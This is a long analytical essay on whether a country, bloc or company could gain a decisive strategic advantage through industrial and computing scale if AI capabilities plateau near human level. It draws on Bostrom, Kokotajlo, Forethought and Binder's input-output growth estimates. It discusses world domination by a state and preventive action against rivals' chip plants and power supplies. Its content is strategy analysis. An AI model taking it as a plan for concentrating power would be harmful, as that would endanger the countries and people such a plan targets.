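# Decisive strategic advantage from industrial and computing scale without superior AI intelligence

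## What would it mean to win by scale instead of by smarter AI?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals so large that its holder could take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Since then, people have usually assumed that such a lead would come from owning the smartest AI.

A decisive strategic advantage might also come from scale. Suppose AI systems everywhere levelled off at about the ability of skilled people. One country could still run many more of them than anyone else, and own more of the robots, power stations and factories they operate. Could that lead in quantity alone grow until the country could overrule everyone else and, above all, stop rivals from building their own AI?

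### Having the advantage and using it

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes Bostrom's definition, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its "technological and other advantages" are great enough to give it complete domination of the world. Because the definition includes "other" advantages, the advantage doesn't have to lie in intelligence, or even in technology. A large enough stock of ordinary factories would count.

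The standard is relative, though. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short EA Forum reference entry. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant state may need to be safe from present and future attack. On that reading, a state that could destroy every rival but would itself be destroyed in the process is not dominant.

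Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, illustrates the size of lead involved with historical examples. Kokotajlo guesses that if the whole of Germany as it stood in 1939 were sent back to 1910, it would beat the entire world of that year about nine times in ten. The actual Germany of 1939 lost to a coalition of its contemporaries. The other examples include iron-hulled steamships, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and aircraft fighting aircraft thirty years older. In all of these cases the advantage comes from better equipment, whereas a leader by scale would have roughly the same equipment as everyone else and much more of it. The examples therefore support the case for scale less than they seem to.

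Kokotajlo also keeps the ability to take over apart from the decision to do it. A project with the ability might decline to use it, or might use it only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. There is one partial precedent. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and did not try to conquer the world with them. (Whether it could have is doubtful. The stockpile was small at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a huge part of its territory and army.)

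The distinction between ability and intention matters more for scale than for superintelligence, because a country can grow without meaning anyone harm. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, observes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world without aggression or breaking any international norm. Its government might gain the ability to dominate other countries before anyone in it intended to, and its neighbours would have to plan for that ability whatever the government intended.

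### The usual route, and the assumption that closes it

The familiar path to a decisive advantage is through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the loop can continue without extra chips. The systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, and these find even better algorithms.

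According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this feedback loop can sustain itself if doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Otherwise, it dies away. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the first generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of its successors, but those successors improve the next generation by only a factor of 1.5, so progress starts slowing at once. The same paper gives roughly even odds that the loop accelerates.

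If the loop does accelerate, a short lead in time becomes a long lead in technology. Kokotajlo's example assumes something milder than a full explosion. If the Industrial Revolution had run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would have equaled a thirty-year lead at the original pace. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would end up able to take over.

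*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that feedback loops must stop somewhere, but places that point far above human ability, partly because language models still seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, by one measure of computation. The plateau assumption is that every developer's AI levels off much lower, near the best human experts in broad practical, scientific and strategic ability.

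The word "broad" is necessary in that assumption because AI already exceeds human level at some tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI systems produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

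So the plateau is a claim about the abilities needed to run a factory, direct a research programme or plan a war. The argument still holds if AI is superhuman at proving theorems, as long as this gives its owner no plan that a rival's AI could not match. Hacking is a harder case. Binder reports that the US government briefly put export controls on one model, Claude Fable 5, because of its hacking ability. A narrow skill like that could decide a conflict by itself if only one side had it, so an uneven plateau has to mean that rivals match each other in their strongest skills as well as in general ability.

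Present evidence shows no levelling off in AI capabilities, so any argument that relies on a plateau is conditional on something that has not happened. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measure of the length of tasks that leading models can complete and finds that it is still growing exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

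### What a plateau leaves open

Bostrom's book distinguishes three kinds of system: those that think better than people, those that think as people do but much faster, and large numbers of minds working together. A plateau in AI intelligence rules out only the first, and anyone who buys enough chips can still have the other two.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a cautious scenario in which AI matches human researchers just as training runs stop growing. Software efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the stock of chips for running AI doubles every year, so total AI research effort grows about fivefold annually. If software efficiency stopped improving too, hardware growth alone would still multiply the research workforce about a thousandfold in ten years, with no individual worker any smarter than at the start. In the paper's simplest model, a thousandfold increase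 is enough for a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. With slow experiments and scarce equipment taken into account, the paper's estimate of the required increase rises to ten thousandfold, more than hardware alone would provide in that time.

Technology can therefore keep improving after AI levels off, because a very large AI workforce could keep developing better batteries and robots. This complicates the idea of winning by scale, since a leader with more AI workers might end up with better machines as well as more of them. It would still count as a scale advantage here, because the extra discoveries would come from having more AI workers of the same quality.

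In a race between rivals, the main effect of a shared limit on AI intelligence is that laggards catch up and the leader cannot pull away by building smarter AI. When each side's AI engineers are equally good, the advantage depends on how many each side can run and on the labor, electricity and machine tools available to them.

Kokotajlo's model of how a lead grows suggests that a plateau in AI would erode the leader's advantage in AI itself. Each project in the model can use every public innovation plus its private hoard. The project with the largest hoard is ahead, even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster, and it stays ahead by adding to the hoard faster than leaks, spies and sales drain it. Once AI plateaus, there are no new AI innovations to add, so the hoard stops growing while the leaks continue. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion through economics. A leader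 that reaches the ultimate limits of technology stops growing, and the others catch up, unless the leader has meanwhile seized something that nobody can copy, such as most of the solar system's energy.

The assumption that makes scale important also makes a lead in scale harder to keep, though it isn't obvious how much harder. A follower with the full plans of a chip plant still has to build it, which currently takes years. And a leader whose huge AI workforce keeps improving robots and mining equipment has new secrets to guard, even if none of them are about AI itself. A lead in scale is hardest to keep when both AI and the technology around it have stopped improving.

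### Who might lead, and in what

A state is the obvious candidate to win by scale because it can tax, direct investment, forbid exports and command an army. A bloc of states would start with a larger economy. Forethought estimates that the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and more than half together with its allies. But a bloc has to hold together, and its members may worry that once they are far ahead of the rest of the world, some of them will pull ahead of the others.

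Forethought also considers whether a single company could win this way, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". A company can coordinate itself better than a country can, so it can more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals learn how to catch up. But even on a generous assumption, it would start with about $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with some $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and its government would have strong reasons to step in.

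The leader in scale need not be the leader in AI. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and then win the race to industrial dominance. This question matters more if AI capabilities plateau, because a state that reaches the plateau late has no lasting disadvantage in AI quality and may be better at building industrial capacity.

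Four quantities matter here: compute, robots, energy and total output. Compute, the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, determines how many AI workers can run at once and how fast. Robots do the physical work that those workers plan. Energy limits both compute and robots. Total output determines how much an actor can spend on more of everything, including weapons. A surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. For example, a country with far more chips than it has electricity to run can't use the extra chips. Forethought concedes that its models treat output as one number, although growth requires many distinct products and no country makes all of them.

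### Preventive action

Complete world domination is a demanding standard for a strategic advantage. A narrower use is preventive action, in which a leader stops a rival from building or using advanced AI before the rival becomes a threat.

A related, older idea is the "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. One example it gives is a limited AI that prevents every hostile superintelligence from arising. The essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions instead, as a more practical approach with less extreme risk-taking.

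At a plateau, a leader would take preventive action because it feared a rival's growth, so the natural targets are chip plants, power supplies and robot factories. The classic worry that a rival will make a discovery and leap ahead doesn't apply, because at a plateau there is no such discovery to make. (A leader that doubted the plateau would last might also fear a discovery.) Prevention also has no natural end. If the knowledge of how to build human-level AI is widespread, a rival can start again whenever the leader eases the pressure, so the leader has to stay superior for as long as it wants the ban to hold.

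### The chain the argument needs

To get from human-level AI to a decisive advantage by scale alone, four things have to happen.

1. Growth has to become automatic, with factories and robots building more factories and robots and human labour no longer setting the pace. This is the industrial explosion, and Binder's estimate is that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.
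2. The gap between leader and followers has to widen. Fast growth does not guarantee this, since two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same ratio for ever. The lead has to feed itself until the follower cannot restore the balance, a regime that the think tank RAND calls decisive economic advantage.
3. The leader has to convert output into force, or into leverage such as control over supplies that others cannot do without.
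4. Rivals have to fail to stop all this, whether by war, alliance, theft or simply growing quickly themselves.

If each link had an even chance of holding, independent of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in sixteen. But the links are connected. Faster growth makes a given head start worth more and leaves rivals less time to respond, so early success makes the later links more likely to hold. The odds are lowered, however, by the difficulty of hiding industry. An intelligence explosion could take place inside a few guarded data centres, while a country trying to outproduce the rest of the world would have to cover large areas of land with factories and power plants. Its rivals would see this by satellite while they were still strong enough to respond.

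## How fast could an automated economy reproduce itself with today's technology?

An automated economy could grow without waiting for more workers. Today a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, and a new factory is of little use without workers. According to Binder, this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of the remaining investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

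If machines earn about a third of all income and the number of workers is fixed, then by a textbook formula, doubling the stock of machines raises output by only about 26% (two to the power of one third), while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. An economy that keeps adding machines this way eventually spends all its investment on replacements.

If factories can build workers as well as machines, doubling both doubles output, and the extra output can be used for the next doubling. This loop drives the industrial explosion, though "explosion" is a slight overstatement because, with fixed technology, the economy grows by the same very large percentage every year. Accelerating growth requires something more. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for instance, accumulating data lets machines take over more tasks. Data or capital alone gives finite growth in this model,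 but together they drive output to infinity in finite time.

All of this requires AI that can do physical work as well as office work. Binder thinks an AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work, because it could operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery, so a machine under competent control can do skilled manual work. These examples are decent evidence about what the hardware can do but weaker evidence about cost, because remote control has mostly been worth paying for only where a person couldn't be present.

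### From a table of purchases to a growth rate

To estimate how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself, we need to know what it takes to make everything in it, including the machines that make the machines. Much of this information is in input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For example, the column for aluminium smelting lists electricity, ore and machining, and the column for aircraft lists aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

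Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. The answer was right to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. (That was a five-year projection for an economy of familiar shape, which is a much easier test than the one below.)

QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* presents John von Neumann's 1937 model, which describes an economy as a list of activities that each use up some goods in one period and deliver others in the next. The problem is to find the mix of activities whose output covers the largest possible multiple of its own inputs. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady growth the technology allows, achieved by repeating that mix every period and reinvesting all the output.

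Two goods are enough to see how it works. Suppose an economy makes only machines and material.

- Each new machine uses 0.3 units of material.
- Making one machine a year ties up 1 existing machine.
- Making one unit of material a year ties up 1.5 existing machines.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

In an economy with 1,450 machines, 1,000 could build 1,000 new machines a year from 300 units of material, while the other 450 make that material. Building one machine a year therefore occupies 1.45 machines, so the stock produces 1/1.45, or about 0.69, of its own size in new machines each year. A tenth of the stock wears out annually, which leaves a growth rate of about 0.59 a year. If new machines start work at once, the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by 0.59, or 14 months.

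The example also shows why one bad input needn't ruin the result. If poorer ore doubles the machinery needed for each unit of material, from 1.5 to 3, growth falls to 1/1.9 − 0.1, or about 0.43, and the doubling time rises to about 20 months. The drop in growth is substantial but much less than half, because most of the machinery is used outside mining.

With hundreds of goods the logic is the same and the arithmetic needs matrices. Let x be the list of sector outputs, A the goods each sector uses up per unit of output, B the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, and D the capital it must replace each year. The growth rate g then solves

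x = Ax + Dx + gBx

with every sector producing a positive amount. The left side is everything the economy makes. The right side is what it uses up, what it replaces and what it adds.

### What the American tables give

Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could reproduce itself, using 2017 input-output tables for 398 sectors of the US economy. The first part assumes that AI and robots do all the work, but that there are no new inventions and each plant keeps using today's production methods.

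If the robots and AI cost nothing, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year with plants running their present hours, doubling in a little over a year. Running every plant every hour of the week raises the rate to 1.38, doubling the economy every six months. That rate is not quite achievable because equipment needs to cool and cutting tools wear out. Binder expects a robot economy to grow at a rate between 1.38 and the rate for wartime mobilisation, in which plants run day and night with realistic stops for maintenance.

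The next step accounts for the cost of robots and computers by adding them to the goods the economy must make. Binder assumes $30,000 for a robot body made in the volumes of the car industry. A robot working almost continuously at $30 an hour would produce about $260,000 of value a year, and so repay its price in six weeks. With these costs included, the growth rate is 0.56 per year at present working hours and 1.26 with round-the-clock operation. If replacing labour costs ten times as much, the rates fall to 0.33 and 0.69, or doubling times of about two years and one year.

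It may seem odd that a tenfold rise in the price of every worker does so little. The reason is that workers would be a small part of what such an economy builds. In its fastest-growing form, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction is nearly a fifth and machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17%. (Today's economy has nothing like this shape, and Binder finds that getting there would take several years.)

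The tenfold test is less severe for computing than it looks, because the central case relies on an estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. At the central value, one $425,000 server replaces more than a hundred workers. If matching a brain took a hundred times more computation, the server would replace only one or two, and at a wage of $70,000 it would take over four years to pay for itself. An economy built on AI that inefficient could not double every year. Binder counters that the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling fast, and that a plateau in ability need not stop this decline.

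Sector averages can also hide a bottleneck. Advanced chips depend on a few extremely complex machines with long lead times, but a table that groups these chips with ordinary semiconductors will show a small, unremarkable industry. Binder doubts that chips would limit this kind of growth, since they make up little of the total capital, but has not examined the question in detail.

Binder ran a coarser version of the calculation for 18 rich countries and found broadly similar maximum growth rates. Reliable Chinese data weren't available, but Binder expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese production uses more labour and less capital. If every country's maximum growth rate is about the same, none gains a lead over its rivals simply from having better production recipes.

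### Ore, oil, waiting and eating

The table adds Binder's corrections one at a time. Each cell gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Present hours | Wartime shifts | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing at a price | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
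| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

A growing economy has to mine poorer metal ore, but this would slow its growth only slightly. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings. Iron, which matters most, would need about one and a half times as much. Together these increases lower the wartime rate of 0.79 by about 0.02.

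Oil is a harder problem because people have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the rest. If producing each unit of oil and gas took five times as much capital, growth would fall to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate.

A fully electric economy would avoid that limit but grow more slowly. Even at the lower costs projected for 2030, its growth rate would be 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not carry heavy industry through a night. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later explains that growth would be slower because energy is already the sector that limits it most. A power sector built from today's solar panels takes about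 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself.

This makes the table somewhat optimistic. Its third row is meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels, but its figure for wartime shifts is 0.70, while the direct calculation for an electric grid gives 0.45 to 0.50. If delays slow the electric economy in the same proportion as in the table, it would grow at about 0.4 per year and double in roughly 21 months, assuming nothing is consumed. Binder's later essay similarly puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than to one.

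Delays reduce growth more when the economy is growing faster. A two-year building project ties up steel and concrete that an economy doubling every ten months could have used to more than double in size. With no delays, the wartime growth rate is 0.79. Delays of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lower it to 0.66, and delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lower it to 0.46. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because materials keep arriving until just before the building opens. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is plausible for a large plant, although most factories take one to two years.

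The largest correction is for consumption, and it is the one people can choose. Economists usually model this choice as a planner weighing goods now against more goods later. The best growth rate is the maximum rate minus a discount for impatience, all divided by a number, usually between 1 and 2, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In Binder's illustration, this roughly halves growth. A planner who feared a rival would presumably consume less. If two countries start with equal output and a maximum growth rate of 0.80, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

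*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines whether private savers would supply the money. Part of today's investment comes out of wages, so automation that cuts wages quickly can undermine its own funding. In the paper's model, automation "breaks away" once the savings from machines' income alone can maintain the whole system and pay for its next expansion. An economy could have all the technology for an industrial explosion and still fall short of that point, though a determined government could make up the shortfall with taxes.

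### Production designed for machines

Holding every recipe fixed is a strange assumption once workers are cheap, and the third part of Binder's series drops it. That part still allows only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

A factory without people needs no offices, car parks, driver's cabs or payroll department. Removing these, and building as fast as the best current practice, gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling in just over nine months. Cheaper, less durable equipment would bring further savings. In von Neumann's model the growth rate equals the rate of return, so when the economy can double in a year, a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment, because the economy will be far larger for almost all of the machine's working life.

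Older production methods are the more surprising source of growth. American industry has spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per tonne of steel. As a result, the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots did the work, a labour-intensive 1947 steel mill with little machinery would reproduce faster than a modern one. Binder lets the model use the cheapest production method from five different years. The best-supported version compares only goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours and gives 1.12. The most generous versions give 1.7 to 1.8.

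Binder's central estimate of the growth rate with redesigned production is between 1 and 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the first calculation because Binder did not recompute the effect of resource depletion, and because some of the figures for how far engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment are estimates by an AI model, Claude, that are not supported by measurements.

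The delay in bringing new machines into service also limits how much better recipes can speed up growth. If machines could grow at rate a with no delay, but each takes T years to come into service, the actual growth rate g solves g = a × e^(−gT), where e is about 2.718. With a six-month delay, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 2 a year grows at about 1.1. Doubling its productivity, which raises a to 4, increases the actual rate only to about 1.7. Beyond a certain point, shortening the delay raises growth more than improving productivity does.

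### Cruder estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar answer in 2025 using much simpler methods. One of their estimates compares the value a factory adds each year with the value of its capital. If labour were free, a factory that adds as much value in a year as its buildings and machines are worth could pay for a copy of itself in about a year.

The same calculation can be done for the whole US economy. By Binder's count, American industry uses about $34 trillion of capital, including public roads and waterworks. US output in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion. Dividing output by capital gives 0.57 a year before subtracting wear, close to the 0.61 from the 398-sector calculation. The agreement is partly luck, because much of US output is services such as haircuts and insurance, which can't be used to build factories.

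The other estimate is the time a robot takes to earn back its cost, which is likely to mislead as a guide to growth. Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks, but that doesn't mean the economy could double in six weeks, because the robot earns its $260,000 only when it has a factory to work in. Payback time is useful for showing that robots won't be the bottleneck. The ratio of output to capital is a better guide to growth, and the full input-output calculation is better still, because it also accounts for the production of inputs such as steel.

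Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, making them more productive while robots are still scarce. Then autonomous factories build more robots and factories, initially doubling about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology (very small machines that assemble materials with great precision) would allow far faster growth. Binder's first and third parts concern only the middle stage.

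The idea predates recent progress in AI. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson published a model in which machines take over human jobs and can multiply like other capital, and economic growth rises tenfold or more. Binder lists it among several earlier estimates that agree with a doubling time of around a year. These estimates support that figure less than their agreement suggests, because they all assume full automation and their results depend mostly on that assumption.

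### Why many economists expect far less

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity over the next decade. He multiplied the share of tasks AI would affect by the savings on each. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports his result as at most 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied that different readings of the same evidence gave 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Binder objects that Acemoglu's forecast essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. That seems right, so the forecast has little bearing on an economy in which AI can do nearly everything.

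Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a better argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They treat production as a chain of essential tasks, so output depends mainly on the scarcest one. Suppose there are twenty equally important tasks that substitute poorly for each other (an elasticity of substitution of one half). If machines make nineteen of them free and unlimited while people do the twentieth as before, output rises twentyfold and then stops. They argue that these "weak links" explain why decades of rapid progress in computing never made the whole economy grow as fast as the computer industry.

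Jones and Tonetti fit the model to seventy years of American data and project it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. They estimated which tasks firms automated in which year by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic", so the projected dates are uncertain.

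Even under the twentyfold ceiling, production could double more than four times, which could give a state a large advantage over its rivals. Binder replies to the weak-link argument with a similar calculation. If people must still do one task in twenty, moving all of them to that task lets production grow about twentyfold before labour runs short. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, at perhaps 1% of all tasks. By Binder's arithmetic, that would allow a hundredfold increase. But this arithmetic overstates the possible growth because people aren't interchangeable. A former lorry driver can't approve the design of a chip plant, and training enough people who can would take years.

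Theorists who accept weak links disagree about whether they prevent runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if the remaining tasks are automated quickly enough.

Evidence from the present economy so far favours slow growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the accompanying rise in share prices is included. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*,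 Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on productivity and note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Furman's figures show that US spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for costs. An industrial explosion would begin with a rush to build factories, so the AI boom isn't one yet. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

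### Two different disagreements

Most of this dispute is about whether full automation will happen. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links. Binder accepts that slow growth may be the right forecast, and says only that it is a forecast about technology. Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Productivity figures for 2026 can't settle what would follow full automation, since people still do nearly all of the physical work.

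The plateau assumption includes much of the progress that is missing from the slow forecasts. If AI matches the best people across most work, it is still uncertain whether AI can do the rest, whether robots will be good enough to put its knowledge to use, and how long firms will take to adopt AI and robots.

The second disagreement is about what to measure. Economists forecast GDP, which weights goods and services by price, while Binder counts physical output. As machines make more machines, manufactured goods become cheap and their share of GDP shrinks, while the share of nursing and childcare grows if people still do that work. GDP could then grow modestly while the output of steel, robots and missiles doubled every year or two. The economists' measure may well be better for judging living standards, but physical output matters more for military strength, and the only weak links that count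 there are those in mines, power stations, construction and factories.

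## How long would the build-out take from today's factories?

A maximum growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, so it isn't a forecast. Today's economy makes too little of what goes into a factory. Machinery is the largest gap, but according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, primary metals such as steel would also have to rise from 0.6% of American output to nearly 7%. Construction, already a large industry, would have to quadruple its share.

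Money alone can't quickly increase the supply of machine tools and building workers. If AI able to do all human work arrived tomorrow, investors would outbid everyone else for both. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, idle factories to restart, and perhaps factory employment to grow while the boom lasts.

### A small seed

A simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a first estimate. Suppose investors divert a fraction s of today's yearly output Y into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital K grows by its own reproduction at rate g, and also from the outside money:

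dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the whole of the old economy. That takes capital of vY, where v is the ratio of capital to yearly output. Setting K equal to vY and solving for t gives

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

We set g to 0.56, the American rate at present working hours with the price of robots and computing included. We set s to 0.13 because the United States puts about 13% of its output into buildings, equipment and housing, and the rest of the economy makes little that an automated sector could use. With v at 3, gv/s is 12.9. The natural logarithm of 1 + gv/s is 2.63, and dividing it by g gives 4.7 years for the first doubling.

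A v of 3 is about right for the American economy as a whole, though perhaps slightly high, since fixed assets are worth roughly $50 trillion, or 2.6 times the output of 2017. But much of that capital is housing. A sector that grows at 0.56 a year by reinvesting all it makes must produce 56% of the value of its capital every year, so its v is 1/0.56, or about 1.8. With that value the doubling takes 3.9 years, so the choice of v changes the answer by less than a year.

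The size of the seed matters surprisingly little. If investors divert only 1% of output, the doubling takes 9.2 years, and if they divert 0.1%, it takes 13.3. Making the seed 130 times smaller therefore less than triples the wait. Outside money buys the first machines, but after that the sector mostly grows by itself, so halving the seed delays it by at most one doubling time, about 15 months. Halving g lengthens the wait far more, from 4.7 years to 7.2.

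### Which industries double first

The formula assumes that a dollar of investment can buy whatever the automated sector needs. Binder drops that assumption in a larger model, which divides the American economy into 71 industries and lets an imaginary planner decide at every moment which to expand. No industry can produce more than its installed equipment allows. The planner must keep supplying people with everything they consume today and can't import extra machinery.

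The planner's final goal hardly affects the result. By the turnpike theorem, a standard result in growth theory, the best long plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and turn to the desired product only near the end. A government that wanted as many missiles as possible in ten years would spend most of that time building steelworks and machine-tool plants.

Machinery and metals double within months in this model, because they are small today and other industries can spare the inputs. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to grow, because it is already large and each new power station takes a lot of capital. Since everything else needs energy, the time to double electricity output is probably the best single measure of how fast the whole economy is growing.

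At present working hours, electricity output doubles 4.3 years into the build-out, again at 6.2 years and a third time at 7.7 years. With wartime shifts, the three doublings come at 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years. The number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million by the fourth year and to hundreds of millions by the eighth.

Stripping existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of their value. People are using most of that capital, and some of it, such as housing, is of little use for making steel.

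Construction delays and consumption matter more. The next table assumes wartime shifts. Each cell gives the years until electricity output doubles, then the years until it quadruples.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as industry can absorb | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| At most 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
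| At most 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

Reinvesting more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed up the build-out, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. So a government that cut consumption as far as it could would finish the first doubling only a couple of months sooner than one that reinvested half of output, and the second about half a year sooner. Raising reinvestment from 30% to 50% would save considerably more time, but it would be hard because people now consume about four-fifths of output.

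Living standards couldn't rise straight away, either. Several industries already sell their whole surplus to consumers, and in the model they need about a year to build capacity before they can supply both more consumption and more growth.

The wartime shifts are the assumption most open to doubt. In the first year there are hardly any robots to staff the extra shifts, so people would have to do it. Many might be available if AI had just taken over their office jobs, though they would need to live near the factories and learn the work.

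*The Industrial Explosion*, the essay that sets out Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, is much more optimistic about this period. It argues that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots do most of the work. That is hard to reconcile with an electricity supply that takes two to four years to double. The two estimates are compatible only if AI finds ways to make far more from the same machines and power, which the 71-industry model does not allow for because it holds every production method fixed. Better management can surely raise output from existing plants, but a tenfold increase looks like far too much to count on if AI is no better than a skilled human manager.

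### What robot makers could manage

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how quickly manufacturers could make more robots if demand suddenly became enormous. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the factories, and mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots. Their study is therefore a useful check on the first few years, before robots can take over their own production.

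Factories worldwide made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which firms buy for inspection and security work, was doubling every ten months, and production of robotic arms every eight years.

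To see how much a shock might speed this up, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The last column converts their growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
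| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
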